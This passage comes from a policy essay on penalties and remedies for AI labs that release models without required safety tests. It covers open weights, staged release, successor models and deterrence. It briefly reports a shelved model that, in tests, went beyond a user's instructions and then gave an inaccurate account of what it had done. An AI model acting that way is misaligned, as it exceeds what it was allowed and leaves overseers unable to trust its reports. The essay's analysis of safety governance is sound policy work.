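These remedies are so weak that a developer of open-weight models should do most of its safety work before publication. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how one company tries to do this. Before releasing its Inkling models, the company retrained versions of them to comply with harmful requests and tested those versions, because someone else was likely to retrain the models the same way. It also gave four outside organisations early access. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of the open models people could already download.

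A developer that has skipped its tests shouldn't make the same argument. Thinking Machines reached its conclusion by testing, and a developer without valid results doesn't know how its model compares with others. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases, even if each increase looks acceptable by itself.

Thinking Machines also recommends widening access in stages, starting with a hosted version that the company can monitor and withdraw. Tse and colleagues describe a staged release of GLM-5.3 in which selected security partners evaluated the model first, then more people got access to a hosted version, and the developer published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, develops open-weight models, so its support for delay is worth taking seriously.

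A hosted stage also gives people time to discover and admit a process failure. If the lab in the timing example had hosted its model for 60 days before publishing the weights, every remedy in the table would still have worked when it admitted the failure on day 30. For WizardLM-2, one day of hosting would have been enough.

### When the lab has already replaced the model

A hosted model, by contrast, may not stay in use long enough for a remedy to matter. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release in July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra in September. At that pace, several models would have launched during the ten months that European regulators spent on the Synapse medicines, and all of them would have gone out of use before a case as slow as Dakota Access ended.

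If the model is no longer in use, it can't be withdrawn, but whatever caused the failure may remain. The remedy could instead apply to the model's successor, the lab's freedom to release its next model, or the people who approved the original release.

Applying the remedy to the successor makes most sense if the two models share the fault. A lab often argues that a new model is safe because it is only slightly more capable than the last one. If nobody tested the last one properly, that comparison provides very little evidence of safety. Tse and colleagues recommend re-testing the affected parts whenever the developer materially changes the training, the tools or the form of release. After a process failure, a lab should also run the missing test on every current model whose safety case relied on the old result, even if the model has hardly changed.

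The successor may not have the same flaw, though, if it was trained differently and tested properly. The lab should have to show that it was, and if it can, the successor should stay in use.

Shelving a successor model before release, when no customer depends on it, is much less disruptive than withdrawing it a month after launch. OpenAI, for example, decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to IANS's news agency report *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model could go beyond a user's instructions in tests and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done.

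A limit on a lab's next release is harder to avoid by replacing the current model, since the lab nearly always has another one coming. Similarly, the FDA's policy is to stop reviewing new applications from companies with unreliable data. AI labs could promise to get an outside reviewer's approval for their next launch after a serious failure. According to TechSpot, an executive order now asks labs to let federal officials use each new model 30 days before its launch. Officials could use that time to check whether any re-test from an earlier model is unfinished.

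The drawback of delaying a lab's next model is that it may be safer than the one people are using. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident. Delaying Astra to punish a failure involving Sol could have kept people on the worse model for longer. A lab should therefore be free to release a successor that has passed valid tests and replaces the faulty model, and a regulator that wants to punish the lab should fine it instead.

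The people who approved a model may still be at the company after the model has gone, and holding them responsible could change how they behave next time. The lab would also find it hard to treat personal penalties as a routine business expense. But the person who signed may have relied on a test they had no reason to doubt, and companies tend to blame junior staff. It may also be unclear who made the decision. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies they reviewed a score of zero for involving internal auditors, who would normally check who approved what. Personal penalties should be reserved for people who approved a release knowing that a required test was missing, or who hid the failure afterwards.

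### Is it enough to fix the process?

Some people will object that these remedies focus on the past. Once a model is out, they would argue, a lab that has admitted a failure should repair its process and move on, because the only useful question is how to make the next release safer. In their view, establishing who broke which rule on a retired model takes staff time away from testing the new one. Penalties also give people a reason to hide their mistakes, which makes future failures harder to prevent.

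The WizardLM-2 release went wrong because a team forgot a step in a process it didn't know well. A threat of punishment wouldn't have reminded the team, but software that blocked the publication of any weights without the safety board's approval would have stopped the release. For an honest mistake like that, repairing the process is the best remedy and may be the only one needed.

The argument fails when the lab can choose. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a lab gains $70 million by launching two weeks early without a test. If it only has to improve its procedures later, it keeps nearly all the money, and its managers learn that skipping the test was a good decision. They will be tempted to do the same with the next model, so a policy aimed only at future releases would make those releases less safe.

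To remove the temptation to skip tests, the penalty has to cost the lab at least as much as it gained, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. If half of all skipped tests come to light, the lab should lose about $140 million for each one discovered. This could be a fine, or a delay of about four weeks to its next launch if the next model would earn money at the same rate. The penalty should also be smaller if the lab discloses promptly, because otherwise it would do better to keep quiet until the model is no longer in use.

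Deterrence only works if someone can prove that the lab broke a rule. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments often make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its word, and that what counts as a violation of California's law is still legally unclear. This is a good reason to write clearer rules, but until labs have them, penalties may fall mostly on the labs whose commitments are specific enough to check.

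The case for deterrence is stronger for open weights, because so little else works after release. A developer that knowingly publishes an untested model can't make up for it by repairing its process, and no one else can make up for it either. The penalty should reflect that the decision was irreversible, and it shouldn't shrink just because the developer has since deleted its own copy.
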